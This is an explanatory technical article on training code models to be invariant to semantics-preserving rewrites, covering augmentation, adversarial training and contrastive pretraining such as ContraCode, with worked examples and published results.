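# Training code models for invariance: transformation-based augmentation, contrastive learning and adversarial training

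## What invariance means for a code model and how training can teach it

A code model is a neural network trained on the text of programs. Some write software, while others classify programs, search large collections of them or look for bugs. Two programs can look quite different and behave identically. A rewrite that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged is a semantics-preserving transformation, and applying one or more of these to a program produces a variant of it. Code models often give different answers for a program and its variants. Training for invariance tries to remove that weakness by including variants of the same program in the training data.

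The weakness has persisted across several generations of models, though unevenly. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was right on 99% of the original programs and about 76% of versions with renamed variables or restructured code. Gemini 3 Pro started at the same level and stayed above 95%, so a high score on ordinary programs doesn't reliably predict how a model will do on their variants. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could fix known issues in real software repositories after parts of the code had been rewritten. The share of issues fixed fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

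### One function and its variants

The C function below adds up the first `n` numbers of an array.

```c
int sum(int a[], int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        total += a[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

Renaming replaces every occurrence of a variable's name with a new name:

```c
int sum(int q[], int m) {
    int zed = 0;
    for (int k = 0; k < m; k++) {
        zed += q[k];
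    }
    return zed;
}
```

Dead-code insertion adds a statement that never runs, or one whose result nothing uses:

```c
int sum(int a[], int n) {
    int total = 0;
    if (0) { total = -1; }
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        total += a[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

The counting loop can also become a while-loop. The counter's starting value moves in front of the loop and its increment moves to the end of the body:

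```c
int sum(int a[], int n) {
    int total = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        total += a[i];
        i++;
    }
    return total;
}
```

*SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about code changes, lists all three of these rewrites, along with swapping operands, as common practice.

The loop rewrite has a trap in it. Suppose the original function skips negative numbers with a `continue` statement, which jumps straight to the next round of the loop:

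```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
}
```

The same recipe now produces this:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

On the array 3, −1, 4, the for-loop gives 7, but the while-loop runs forever. When it reaches −1, the `continue` jumps back to the test and skips `i++`, so the loop reads −1 again. A for-loop still runs its increment after a `continue`. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the rewrite only to loops whose body contains no `continue`.

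Nearly every transformation has a precondition of this sort. Replacing `x++` with `x += 1` is safe only if nothing uses the value of the expression, because `x++` evaluates to the old value and `x += 1` to the new one. In Python, `x += e` and `x = x + e` agree for numbers but can differ for lists, because `x += e` changes the existing list, which other variables may share, while `x = x + e` builds a new one.

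### Why equivalence comes from construction

The `continue` example also shows what "unchanged behaviour" has to include. Mahmud and colleagues require that, on every possible input, the two programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same externally visible effects, and either both halt or both run forever. Other definitions suit other purposes. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of equivalent and inequivalent program pairs, ignores rounding errors when comparing GPU programs and, for contest solutions, counts only the inputs that the problem statement allows.

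No algorithm can always correctly decide whether two programs are equivalent, so we can't rely on a checker to find every equivalent pair among programs collected from the internet. For any program P, we can write a version of `sum` that runs P, discards its output, and then adds up the array. This version is equivalent to the original `sum` if and only if P halts. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

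Researchers instead start from one program and apply only rewrites for which they have a general argument that behaviour is preserved. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls this approach correct-by-construction. If each rewrite preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of them, so a handful of rewrites yields a great many variants of one program.

The guarantee holds only if the rules are correct and the software applies them correctly. Mahmud and colleagues ran each of their 14 transformations against the test suites of three Python projects, roughly 43,000 tests in all, and no test outcome changed. They add that tests cover only part of a program's behaviour, so they cannot show that the rest is unchanged. Their caution is justified, since a manual check in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) found that 23 of 39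 published transformations changed what the code did.

### Invariance and equivariance

A model $f$ is invariant under a transformation $t$ if it gives the same output before and after the rewrite, for every program $x$:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

Invariance is the right requirement when the correct answer depends only on what the program does, as in finding bugs, predicting a program's output and recognising that two programs solve the same problem. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the practical reason that developers will stop trusting a bug detector if its result changes when someone reorders two independent statements.

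For models that write code, strict invariance would often be a fault. Delete the last line of `sum` and ask a model to complete the function. The right completion of the original is `return total;`. For the renamed variant it is `return zed;`, and a model that still answered `return total;` would refer to a variable that no longer exists. What one wants here is equivariance, where the output changes in the way that matches the change in the input:

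$$f(t(x)) = M_t(f(x))$$

Here $M_t$ is the matching change to the output, replacing `total` with `zed`. Invariance is the special case in which $M_t$ changes nothing. $M_t$ is easy to write down for renaming but can be less clear for structural rewrites. A patch for the while-loop version of `sum` has to fit the lines of that version, and several patches may do equally well.

Invariance is also not enough on its own, since a bug detector that answers "no bug" for every program is perfectly invariant. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, therefore pair it with an opposite requirement. A correct prediction should stay the same when an edit preserves the correct label, but change when an edit removes or introduces a security flaw. Every training method below needs something that stops the model from ignoring its input,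 such as the labels in supervised training.

### Where in training the variants enter

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of code without human labels, typically by predicting hidden or upcoming parts of the text. Fine-tuning is a shorter second stage, in which the model learns from examples of a particular task, such as functions labelled as buggy or correct.

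An encoder turns a program into a vector, a list of numbers that other software can compare or classify. Encoders are small by present standards (the common ones have about 125 million parameters), and He and colleagues point out that they are still used for bulk work that takes little compute, such as removing duplicates from training data and retrieving code for larger systems. Generative models, which include the large language models behind coding assistants, produce text piece by piece and get most of the public attention. Much of the research on invariance concerns encoders, for which the goal is easier to state: equivalent programs should get nearly the same vector.

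### Three training objectives

Let $x$ be a program, $y$ the correct answer for it and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is small when the model's answer for $x$ is close to $y$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over the training examples. Let $T$ be a set of permitted transformations, including sequences of them, and $Q$ a rule for drawing a transformation from $T$ at random.

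Data augmentation minimises the average loss over randomly drawn variants:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q} \; L(\theta, t(x), y)$$

In practice, the training software samples one or a few variants of each program and either adds them to the data or replaces the original with them. The formula keeps the answer $y$ fixed, which is correct when the task requires invariance. If the task requires equivariance, the target must change from $y$ to $M_t(y)$.

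Adversarial training replaces the average over variants with the worst case:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{t \in T} \; L(\theta, t(x), y)$$

The nested form, a maximisation inside a minimisation, became standard in machine learning with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) adapted it to program transformations in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. Suppose a program has four variants, with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. Augmentation minimises their average, 0.6, which includes the three easy variants, while adversarial training minimises only the largest loss, 2.0.

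This training requires a search for that worst variant. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, a function with three arguments has about a trillion possible renamings, so any practical method can only approximate the maximum. The worst case also depends on $T$, so a model trained only against the hardest renaming has not been trained to handle rewritten loops.

Contrastive learning works on an encoder's vectors and needs no labels. Write $s(x, x')$ for the similarity of the vectors of two programs, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, so that 1 means the same direction. A program and one of its variants form a positive pair. The program and some unrelated program $x_j$ form a negative pair. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is low when the positive is much more similar to $x$ than the negatives are:

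$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q} \left[ -\log \frac{\exp(s(x,t(x))/\tau)}{\exp(s(x,t(x))/\tau) + \sum_{j} \exp(s(x,x_j)/\tau)} \right]$$

The constant $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how strongly differences in similarity count. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced the loss in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* for speech, images, text and simulated environments. They describe it as the ordinary classification loss for picking the positive from several candidates. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of the correct choice, computed from the encoder's similarities. Without the negatives, the encoder could score perfectly by giving every program the same vector.

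### InfoNCE in numbers

In this example, the program is `sum` and the positive is its renamed variant. One negative is a function that multiplies the numbers in an array, and the other opens a file. If the similarities to `sum` are 0.9 for the positive, 0.5 for the multiplying function and 0.1 for the file-opening function, dividing them by a temperature of 0.1 gives 9, 5 and 1. The exponentials of these are about 8,103, 148 and 3. The positive's share of their total is 0.98, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that share, about 0.02.

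Now suppose the encoder depends heavily on variable names, so that renaming lowers the first similarity to 0.6. Its exponential drops to about 403, its share drops to 0.73, and the loss rises to about 0.32. The renamed function is still the closest of the three candidates, but the loss is about seventeen times as large as before. Guessing at random among the three would give a loss of 1.10. Training lowers the loss by moving the renamed variant's vector towards the original and the negatives' vectors away from it.

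The temperature sets how the push is divided among the negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, showed that the push on each negative is proportional to $\exp(s/\tau)$. In the example, the multiplying function, which is the near miss, gets about 98% of the push at a temperature of 0.1 but would get 60% at a temperature of 1. Concentrating on near misses helps up to a point. In Wang and Liu's experiments on images, an encoder did clearly worse when all negatives counted equally, but it learned nothing useful when the loss depended only on the nearest negative.

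Another drawback of a low temperature is that the nearest "negatives" may be equivalent programs. If a second variant of `sum` is included among the negatives, with the same similarity as the positive, 0.9, the loss jumps from 0.02 to about 0.70. The encoder has placed all three versions correctly, but training will now push two of them apart. This often happens when a training batch contains several variants of one function, so He and colleagues use a version of the loss that accepts several positives at once. Two people's independent solutions to the same problem raise the same difficulty, and a record of which rewrite produced which file can't be used to identify them as equivalent.

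### Augmentation as averaging over a group

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) gives a mathematical account of why augmentation helps, treating the transformations as a group. In a group, applying one transformation after another is equivalent to applying a single transformation from the group, one transformation changes nothing, and every transformation has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations of an image are the standard example. The orbit of a training example is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce.

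Each training step with a randomly transformed example gives, on average, the gradient of a loss averaged over the whole orbit:

$$\bar{L}(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\, L(\theta, g(x))$$

Here $x$ stands for an example together with its label. If a transformed example is as likely to appear in the data as the original, averaging the loss over each orbit leaves the expected loss unchanged and reduces its variance. The variance of the plain loss is the variance of the orbit averages plus the average variance inside the orbits, and augmentation removes the second part. Suppose one program's two versions have losses 1 and 3, and another's have losses 2 and 6. The four losses have mean 3 and variance 3.5. The orbit averages, 2 and 4, also have mean 3, but their variance is only 1. The other 2.5 came from differences between versions of the same program, which carry no information about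 the task. With less of this noise, the same number of examples gives more precise parameter estimates. Augmentation therefore helps most when the transformations change the loss a lot.

The equal-likelihood condition is hard to meet for code, because real programmers seldom name a variable `zed` and hardly ever write `if (0) { total = -1; }`. Chen and colleagues find that when data satisfy the condition only roughly, averaging still reduces variance but introduces a bias that depends on how far the transformed data lie from the originals. Augmentation can then do more harm than good. This is one theoretical reason to expect that making a model more robust may somewhat reduce its performance on ordinary code.

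Many program rewrites also fail to form a group in the first place. Renaming does fit, since Pei and colleagues note that it amounts to a permutation of the vocabulary, and a permutation can be reversed. Removing dead code cannot be. Once `if (0) { total = -1; }` has gone, nothing in the remaining text indicates which dead statement stood there, or whether there was one. The loop rewrite has a similar defect. Take the while-loop version of `sum` and apply the usual rule for turning a while-loop into a for-loop, which keeps the condition and leaves the other two slots empty:

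```c
int i = 0;
for (; i < n; ) {
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

The result behaves like the original but is a different text. For rewrites without inverses, Pei and colleagues point to the semigroup, a looser structure that does not require them. The augmentation formula still makes sense as an average over whatever variants $Q$ produces, but the variance theorem no longer applies as it stands.

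Averaging the loss does not make the trained model invariant either. Pei and colleagues stress that even training on every possible variant would not guarantee invariance. They instead build the symmetry into the network's architecture, so that reordering independent statements provably cannot change the output. The proof covers only those reorderings, so training is still the more general way to handle renaming, dead code and loops.

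### Measuring what the training buys

Standard accuracy is performance on the original test programs, by whatever measure the task uses. Transformed accuracy is performance on transformed test programs. It can be an average over variants or a worst case, where a program counts as solved only if the model gets every variant right. These two figures can differ widely. If a model is tested on ten programs with four variants each and fails on one variant each of four programs, its average accuracy is 90% (36 of 40 variants), but its worst-case accuracy is 60% (6 of 10 programs).

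The recovery fraction relates the gain from training to the original damage:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{transformed accuracy after} - \text{transformed accuracy before}}{\text{standard accuracy before} - \text{transformed accuracy before}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80 on the original test set and 50 on the transformed one, and robust training raises the 50 to 60. The transformations lowered the score by 30 points and training recovered 10, so the recovery fraction is one third. This fraction can mislead on its own. It would still be one third if the same training had cut standard accuracy from 80 to 70, which few users would want. It also becomes erratic when the original drop is small. If the transformations lower the score by only one point, a one-point fluctuation counts as full recovery.

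None of these numbers measures invariance directly, because changes that raise the score can offset changes that lower it. When Pei and colleagues reordered independent statements, GPT-4's score at predicting function names moved only from 30.3 to 30.7, even though 43% of its predictions changed. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this figure is weak evidence about current systems, but any model's accuracy can stay steady while many of its answers change.

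What a recovery fraction means depends mainly on which transformations the test contains. Suppose a model was trained on renamed programs and, separately, on programs with rewritten loops. Testing it on newly renamed programs applies a known type of rewrite to new code. Testing it on programs that are both renamed and given a while-loop uses a new combination of known rewrites. Adding dead code would test an unseen transformation type, one absent from training. He and colleagues test a new combination. They train on six transformations one at a time, apply all six together at test time, and claim invariance only to that family.

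Risse and Böhme describe earlier work that trained models on identifier renamings chosen by a gradient-based search and tested them on random renamings. Because both procedures rename identifiers, the test doesn't measure robustness to other kinds of rewrite. In Risse and Böhme's own 2023 experiments on vulnerability detectors, augmentation restored about two thirds of the lost performance when training and testing used the same transformation. Performance fell further when the transformations differed.

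## Adding transformed copies to labelled training data

Data augmentation is the simplest way to train on variants because it treats them as ordinary examples and leaves the training procedure unchanged. If `sum` is labelled "correct" in a bug detector's training set, a script adds its renamed and while-loop variants with the same label.

Keeping the label isn't safe for every task. In authorship attribution, where a model identifies who wrote a piece of code, the label depends largely on style. If the script replaces a programmer's habitual variable names but keeps that programmer as the label, the model learns to ignore variable names, which help identify the author.

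### Which rewrites, how many copies and when

Yu, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Data Augmentation by Program Transformation*, built SPAT, a Java transformation tool that other researchers have reused. The documentation for a modified version, SecurityLab-UCD's *SPAT*, lists 18 rules, including renaming local variables, converting between for-loops and while-loops, swapping the branches of an if-statement and splitting a compound condition into nested ifs. Another rule replaces a `continue` inside a loop with an if-else. Applying it first can make it safe to convert a for-loop to a while-loop, so a sequence of rules can produce variants that no single rule can.

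Another SPAT rule turns `"123".equals(x)` into `x.equals("123")`. The two behave the same unless `x` is null, in which case the first returns false and the second throws an exception. The rule could therefore introduce a bug into a function that is still labelled "correct".

The number of copies varies a lot between experiments. *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) quadrupled one training set and doubled another. Larger sets take longer to train on. They also make it harder to tell whether the transformed copies helped, because a model may improve from the extra training steps instead. Some researchers therefore replace originals with transformed copies to keep the total constant.

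The script can make copies once, before training, or make new ones for every epoch (one pass through the training data). With a fixed set and 50 epochs, the model trains on the same few versions of each program 50 times. New copies add variety, but the script then has to run throughout training. The script can choose copies at random or keep only those that meet a criterion, such as being hard for the current model.

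### A comparison of 25 methods

Early results with rewrites like SPAT's were modest. In *Boosting Source Code Learning with Text-Oriented Data Augmentation*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked whether methods designed for ordinary language would do better. They compared seven such methods with 18 refactorings, the usual name for rewrites like renaming and dead-code insertion. One of the 18, however, adds print statements, which changes a program's output.

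Five of the text methods edit the program as if it were prose. Back-translation runs each statement through an English–French translation model and back. Synonym replacement and random insertion put in related words, random deletion drops words, and random swap exchanges two statements. The other two methods, WordMixup and SenMixup, work on the vectors of two programs, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blend them and their labels in the same proportion:

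$$x' = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y' = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the model should output 90% problem A and 10% problem B for a vector that is nine tenths program A and one tenth program B. Such a vector usually doesn't correspond to any real program.

The tasks were identifying which programming problem a program solves, detecting bugs, identifying a program's author and detecting clones (pairs of programs that do the same thing). Dong and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch and fine-tuned two pretrained encoders, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They repeated each run five times and kept the number of training programs per epoch constant, so transformed copies replaced originals. The table gives accuracy (%) on the original test programs of Java250, a set of Java solutions to 250 problems.

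| Training data | Token-count network | Convolutional network | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 71.2 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Random refactoring | 69.0 | 93.2 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| Random swap | 71.8 | 93.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| SenMixup | 75.3 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 96.5 |

The convolutional network gained a lot and the pretrained encoders almost nothing. Dong and colleagues suggest that pretraining already works as a form of augmentation. The small gains could also arise because a model at 96% has little room to improve, but on CodRep1, a harder bug-detection set, CodeBERT started at 69.1% and refactoring added only about one point. High scores can also reflect an easy benchmark. Encoders reach 97% on the clone-detection set used here, while *Auto-SPT* (2025) notes that clone detectors still miss many pairs in the newer GPTCloneBench.

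Refactoring sometimes hurt performance, as Jain and colleagues also found with supervised augmentation. On authorship attribution, it lowered GraphCodeBERT's score from 94.0% to 91.7%, though CodeBERT's rose slightly. Across all models and datasets, the text methods did not significantly outperform either refactoring or no augmentation.

SenMixup and refactoring had opposite effects on CodeBERT when labelled data were scarce, which is when one would expect augmentation to matter most. With 1% of the Java250 training set (480 programs for 250 problems), SenMixup raised accuracy from 49.6% to 55.3%, while refactoring cut it to 34.6%. The constant budget is a likely reason for the drop, because transformed programs replace ordinary ones when there are only about two programs per problem to learn from.

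Dong and colleagues measured robustness with two attacks, MHM and ALERT, which rename local variables to find a version of the program that the model misclassifies. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test programs for which the attack finds such a version, so a lower rate means a more robust model. Random refactoring lowered ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT from 24.5% to 18.3% on clone detection, but raised it from 42.5% to 48.8% on Refactory, a set of correct and buggy student programs.

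Training CodeBERT on code with renamed methods (Java's word for functions) did not reliably protect it against attacks that rename variables, even though the two rewrites are so similar. It lowered the attacks' success rate in 8 of 12 comparisons, never by much more than two percentage points, and raised it in the other four by roughly four to eight points. Drawing at random from all 18 refactorings gave significantly better robustness than any of the four single refactorings that Dong and colleagues tried, which suggests that variety matters more than a close match to the attack.

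### Why broken programs can help

About 15.5% of the augmented training programs in this study had syntax errors, but some of the methods that produced them still did well. Random swap gave GraphCodeBERT its best accuracy on four of the six main datasets. Random deletion lowered the MHM attack's success rate against CodeBERT on Refactory from 35.2% to 29.5%, while refactoring raised it.

A model can't learn equivalence from a program that doesn't compile, because such a program isn't equivalent to any working program. The obvious alternative explanation is regularisation, which means anything in training that discourages a model from memorising its examples. Refactory has only 3,380 training programs, and a model the size of CodeBERT can fit them by relying on accidental details, such as one student's odd choice of variable name. Random noise and renaming both make those details unreliable.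 Mixup also regularises, by penalising abrupt changes of answer between training examples. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that minimising the Mixup loss approximately minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

So when augmentation with equivalent programs raises standard accuracy, part of the gain may have nothing to do with equivalence. Equivalence may still matter, though, because random deletion removed words with a probability of only 1%, which leaves most copies nearly intact, and swapping two independent statements preserves behaviour anyway. Heavier noise could greatly reduce accuracy, as when random insertion lowered CodeBERT's authorship accuracy from 91.0% to 59.9%. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training one model on noisy copies and another on the same number of equivalent copies, then testing both on transformed programs.

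### GenCode: keeping the copies with the highest loss

*GenCode* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of edit and trains on the copies that the current model handles worst. At every epoch, it applies 18 refactorings and five text edits to each training program, computes the model's loss on every resulting candidate, and keeps as many of the highest-loss candidates as there were original programs. On Refactory, it keeps 3,380 of 77,740 candidates. Adversarial training ranks each program's candidates separately, but GenCode ranks all candidates together, so a difficult program can contribute several copies and an easy one none.

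The case for selecting by loss rests on a preliminary experiment. Dong and colleagues drew 100 random groups of augmented programs from an authorship dataset and trained CodeBERT on each. Groups with a higher average loss tended to produce more accurate models, but the correlation weakened as training progressed. The researchers suspect that the examples with a high loss late in training are those the model cannot learn. Wrong labels may be another problem. If a random swap breaks a function labelled "correct", the false label produces a high loss, which makes that copy more likely to be selected.

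GenCode still did better than any single method in the comparison. It raised CodeBERT's accuracy on Java250 from 96.4% to 98.9% and lowered the ALERT attack's success rate from 53.4% to 40.7%. Choosing candidates at random from the same pool gave an accuracy of 98.2%. Across the four datasets, random choice produced between 67% and 84% of CodeBERT's accuracy gain, so ranking by loss accounts for the smaller part. The larger part must come from the varied pool or from the fresh copies. The experiment can't separate these two effects because the competing methods used a fixed set made before training.

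Dong and colleagues also tested the models on programs to which they had applied one of the 18 refactorings, chosen at random. The table gives accuracy (%) without augmentation and with GenCode, and the recovery fraction calculated from the unrounded scores. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a 2024 language model for code.

| Model and task | Standard accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
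| CodeBERT, authorship | 91.0 → 96.2 | 87.6 → 91.2 | 1.08 |
| CodeBERT, bugs | 96.2 → 99.3 | 92.1 → 95.6 | 0.86 |
| CodeBERT, problems | 96.4 → 98.9 | 89.7 → 93.6 | 0.59 |
| CodeBERT, clones | 96.9 → 98.9 | 91.6 → 92.6 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, authorship | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.6 → 93.1 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, bugs | 98.2 → 99.7 | 94.4 → 96.2 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, problems | 98.1 → 99.4 | 92.8 → 92.9 | 0.02 |
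| Qwen2.5-Coder, clones | 98.8 → 99.4 | 93.5 → 94.4 | 0.17 |

CodeBERT's recovery fractions overstate its gain in robustness, because its standard accuracy rose too. The average gap between its standard and transformed accuracy was 4.9 points before GenCode and 5.1 after. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the gap was 5.2 points both times. GenCode made the models better at their tasks but no less sensitive to rewriting, even though every type of rewrite in the test had also appeared in training. One would expect this if most of the benefit came from regularisation.

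Dong and colleagues left plain refactoring out of the same test, so it only comes close to comparing noise with equivalent code. Noise alone had mixed effects. Random deletion raised CodeBERT's accuracy on transformed code from 92.1% to 93.8% in bug detection but lowered it from 87.6% to 69.3% in authorship.

GenCode also needed the most computation of the methods compared, and larger models gained less from it. For two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2-7B, the average improvement was under one point on both original and transformed programs. These models are old and small by today's standards, so the figures don't describe current coding assistants, though Spiess and colleagues still found a weakness of this kind in GPT-5.2.

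### From easy variants to hard ones

Wang and colleagues postponed hard copies instead of selecting them. They first checked that transformed programs are harder to learn. After training on originals and variants together, CodeBERT scored lower on programs that had undergone more transformations. For clone detection and code search, training therefore began with the originals and gradually raised the share of variants, an easy-to-hard order known as a curriculum. For recognising programs that solve the same problem, they instead introduced the easiest problems first.

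They combined this with test-time augmentation, which averages the model's results for a test program and three of its variants. Averaging brings the output closer to invariance without extra training, because errors on individual versions partly cancel, but it roughly quadruples the computation for each test program.

The full method, which includes transformed training copies and test-time augmentation, raised CodeBERT's score for finding programs that solve the same problem from 82.8 to 92.9 out of 100. Most of the gain came from parts of the method other than the training copies. The score was 90.8 without the copies and 87.2 without test-time augmentation. Dropping the rewrites of loops and conditions raised the score to 93.4, so a larger set of transformations isn't always better.

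In code search, where a model has to find the function that matches an English description, the benefit of training copies seems to have depended on the curriculum. GraphCodeBERT originally scored 0.696, on a scale where 1 means that the right function always comes first, and 0.710 with test-time augmentation alone. Adding training copies gave 0.708 without a curriculum and 0.720 with one. The drop from 0.710 to 0.708 is small enough to be chance, but the copies brought no benefit over test-time augmentation alone until Wang and colleagues ordered them. In clone detection, the training copies helped and test-time augmentation made little difference, but the total gain was small, from 0.964 to 0.972.

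### More vulnerability data or more invariance

Labelled security flaws are scarce, so researchers in vulnerability detection have used augmentation mainly to get more data. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, wrote rules that imitate how different programmers write code, for example by negating a condition and swapping the branches. They used these rules to triple a training set of C and C++ functions and left the test set unchanged. CodeBERT's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 75.5% and GraphCodeBERT's from 63.2% to 73.3%, but UniXcoder and PDBERT gained less than half a percentage point. Qi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to what these two models had already learned about program structure during pretraining.

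Qi and colleagues tested only on untransformed functions, unlike Risse and Böhme, so these gains are in standard accuracy and are not evidence of invariance. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the variants and how much from longer training, because there was no control run with three plain copies of each function. The larger training set probably doesn't explain all of it. In a separate comparison, Qi and colleagues' variants raised GraphCodeBERT's accuracy from 59.1% to 67.2%, while the same number of synthetic functions from a public collection slightly lowered it.

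Qi and colleagues also tried transforming only the vulnerable functions and balancing them with untransformed safe ones. UniXcoder's recall, the share of vulnerable functions it flagged, fell from 66.6% to 50.4%, while its precision, the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable, rose from 79.5% to 87.6%. Because every transformed function in training was vulnerable, the model may have come to rely on traces of the transformation, which ordinary test code lacks. When both classes were transformed, recall rose to 67.1%. Anyone who augments a labelled dataset should therefore transform all classes alike.

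A language model can also do the rewriting. In *LLM-based Vulnerable Code Augmentation*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to refactor 576 vulnerable functions, using at least two of 18 listed techniques each time. They also had the model write new vulnerable functions from examples. Each method yielded 3,348 functions for training CodeBERT to identify the type of flaw. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.62 over the nine types with the original data. It rose to 0.64 with newly written functions, 0.65 with refactored ones and 0.67 with both. The test functions were again untransformed, and there were only 83 of them, so the improvement from refactoring amounts to about three more correct answers.

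Refactoring with a language model also loses the guarantee that correct-by-construction rules provide. Only 84.5% of the refactored functions could be parsed. Ouchebara and Dupont did not check whether the flaws had survived, arguing that refactoring preserves them by design. Their prompt forbade removing dangerous operations but allowed adding safety guards, and a null-pointer check is the usual fix for one of the nine flaw types. When they asked GPT-5.1 to confirm the flaws in a sample of the newly written functions, it confirmed none. It also confirmed none for most flaw types in the original, hand-checked dataset, so the check could not show whether the new labels were right.

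## ContraCode: contrastive pretraining on compiler-generated variants

Contrastive pretraining uses no labels, so it avoids the problem of wrong ones. It requires only a record of which texts came from the same program, so it can use any code that a transformation tool can parse. Jain and colleagues developed ContraCode in 2020 and pretrained it on 1,843,099 JavaScript functions from popular GitHub repositories. Only 81,487 of these had both a name and a description, so training on labelled examples would have left most of the code unused.

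ContraCode's encoders have about 20 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its scores are no longer competitive. Its approach is still in use, however. *ComPass* (2026) pretrains an encoder on pairs of equivalent programs before training it to judge whether automatically generated bug fixes are correct.

### Making the variants

Jain and colleagues used 11 transformations, most of them from Babel and Terser, two tools for rewriting JavaScript. Some compress or reformat the code, for example by removing dead code, replacing `(2 + 3) * 4` with `20` or writing `true` as `1`. Others replace names with random words or short tokens. The rest insert dead code, vary how the text splits into tokens, or delete each line with a probability of 0.1.

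Deleting lines can change what a function does. Jain and colleagues describe the other ten transformations as behaviour-preserving, but two don't always meet the strict definition. Dead-code insertion adds logging calls, which change a program's visible output. Another transformation replaces `true` with `1`, which can change a program's behaviour because `true === 1` is false in JavaScript.

Most of the transformations always give the same result for a given function. To get variety, the software goes through them in a fixed order, randomly applying or skipping each one. Jain and colleagues produced up to 20 versions of each function this way and removed duplicates, which left distinct versions for 89% of the functions. One processor core can transform 300 functions per second.

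### Two encoders and a queue

Each positive pair in ContraCode consists of two versions of the same function, and training minimises the InfoNCE loss at a temperature of 0.07. Picking the right version from 100,000 candidates requires much finer distinctions than picking it from three, but encoding 100,000 programs at every training step would take far too much computation.

ContraCode solves this with Momentum Contrast (MoCo), a method from image recognition that uses two encoders with the same architecture. The query encoder turns one version of a function into a vector, and the key encoder does the same for the other. After each step, ContraCode adds the new key vectors to a queue and discards the oldest. The stored vectors are the negatives for later steps, so each step encodes only a small batch of new pairs but compares them with more than 100,000 other programs.

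Stored vectors go out of date as the encoder that produced them changes. For this reason, only the query encoder learns directly from the loss. The key encoder's parameters $\theta_k$ follow the query encoder's parameters $\theta_q$ slowly:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q, \qquad m = 0.999$$

Each step moves the key encoder 0.1% of the way towards the query encoder. Even this can be too fast if the queue turns over slowly. When Jain and colleagues replaced 8 of 65,000 stored vectors at each step, the oldest vectors were 8,125 steps old. By then, the parameters that had produced them made up only 0.03% of the key encoder's running average, and training progressed slowly. Training was much faster with a queue of 125,000 vectors and 96 replacements per step, which raised that share to about 27%. The faster run also used a larger batch, so the queue may not account for all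 of the speedup.

Zubkov, Spirin and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Contrastive Learning with Various Code Representations for Code Clone Detection*, compared MoCo with SimCLR, which takes its negatives only from the current batch. When matching programs with their transformed copies, a small text-based encoder scored 44.7 out of 100 with MoCo but only 1.2 with SimCLR, because SimCLR training failed at every learning rate they tried. An encoder that reads programs as graphs scored 59 with either method. MoCo's queue of negatives therefore seems to make training more reliable without being essential. The method in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* uses a single encoder for both versions of a program.

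### Clone detection with adversarial edits

To test the pretrained encoders, Jain and colleagues collected 274 programs that solve 33 problems from HackerRank, a coding interview practice site. They took the 2,065 pairs that solve the same problem and an equal number of pairs that solve different ones. Without training the encoders further, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the two programs in each pair. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random same-problem pair has a higher similarity than a random different-problem pair, so guessing gives 50%.

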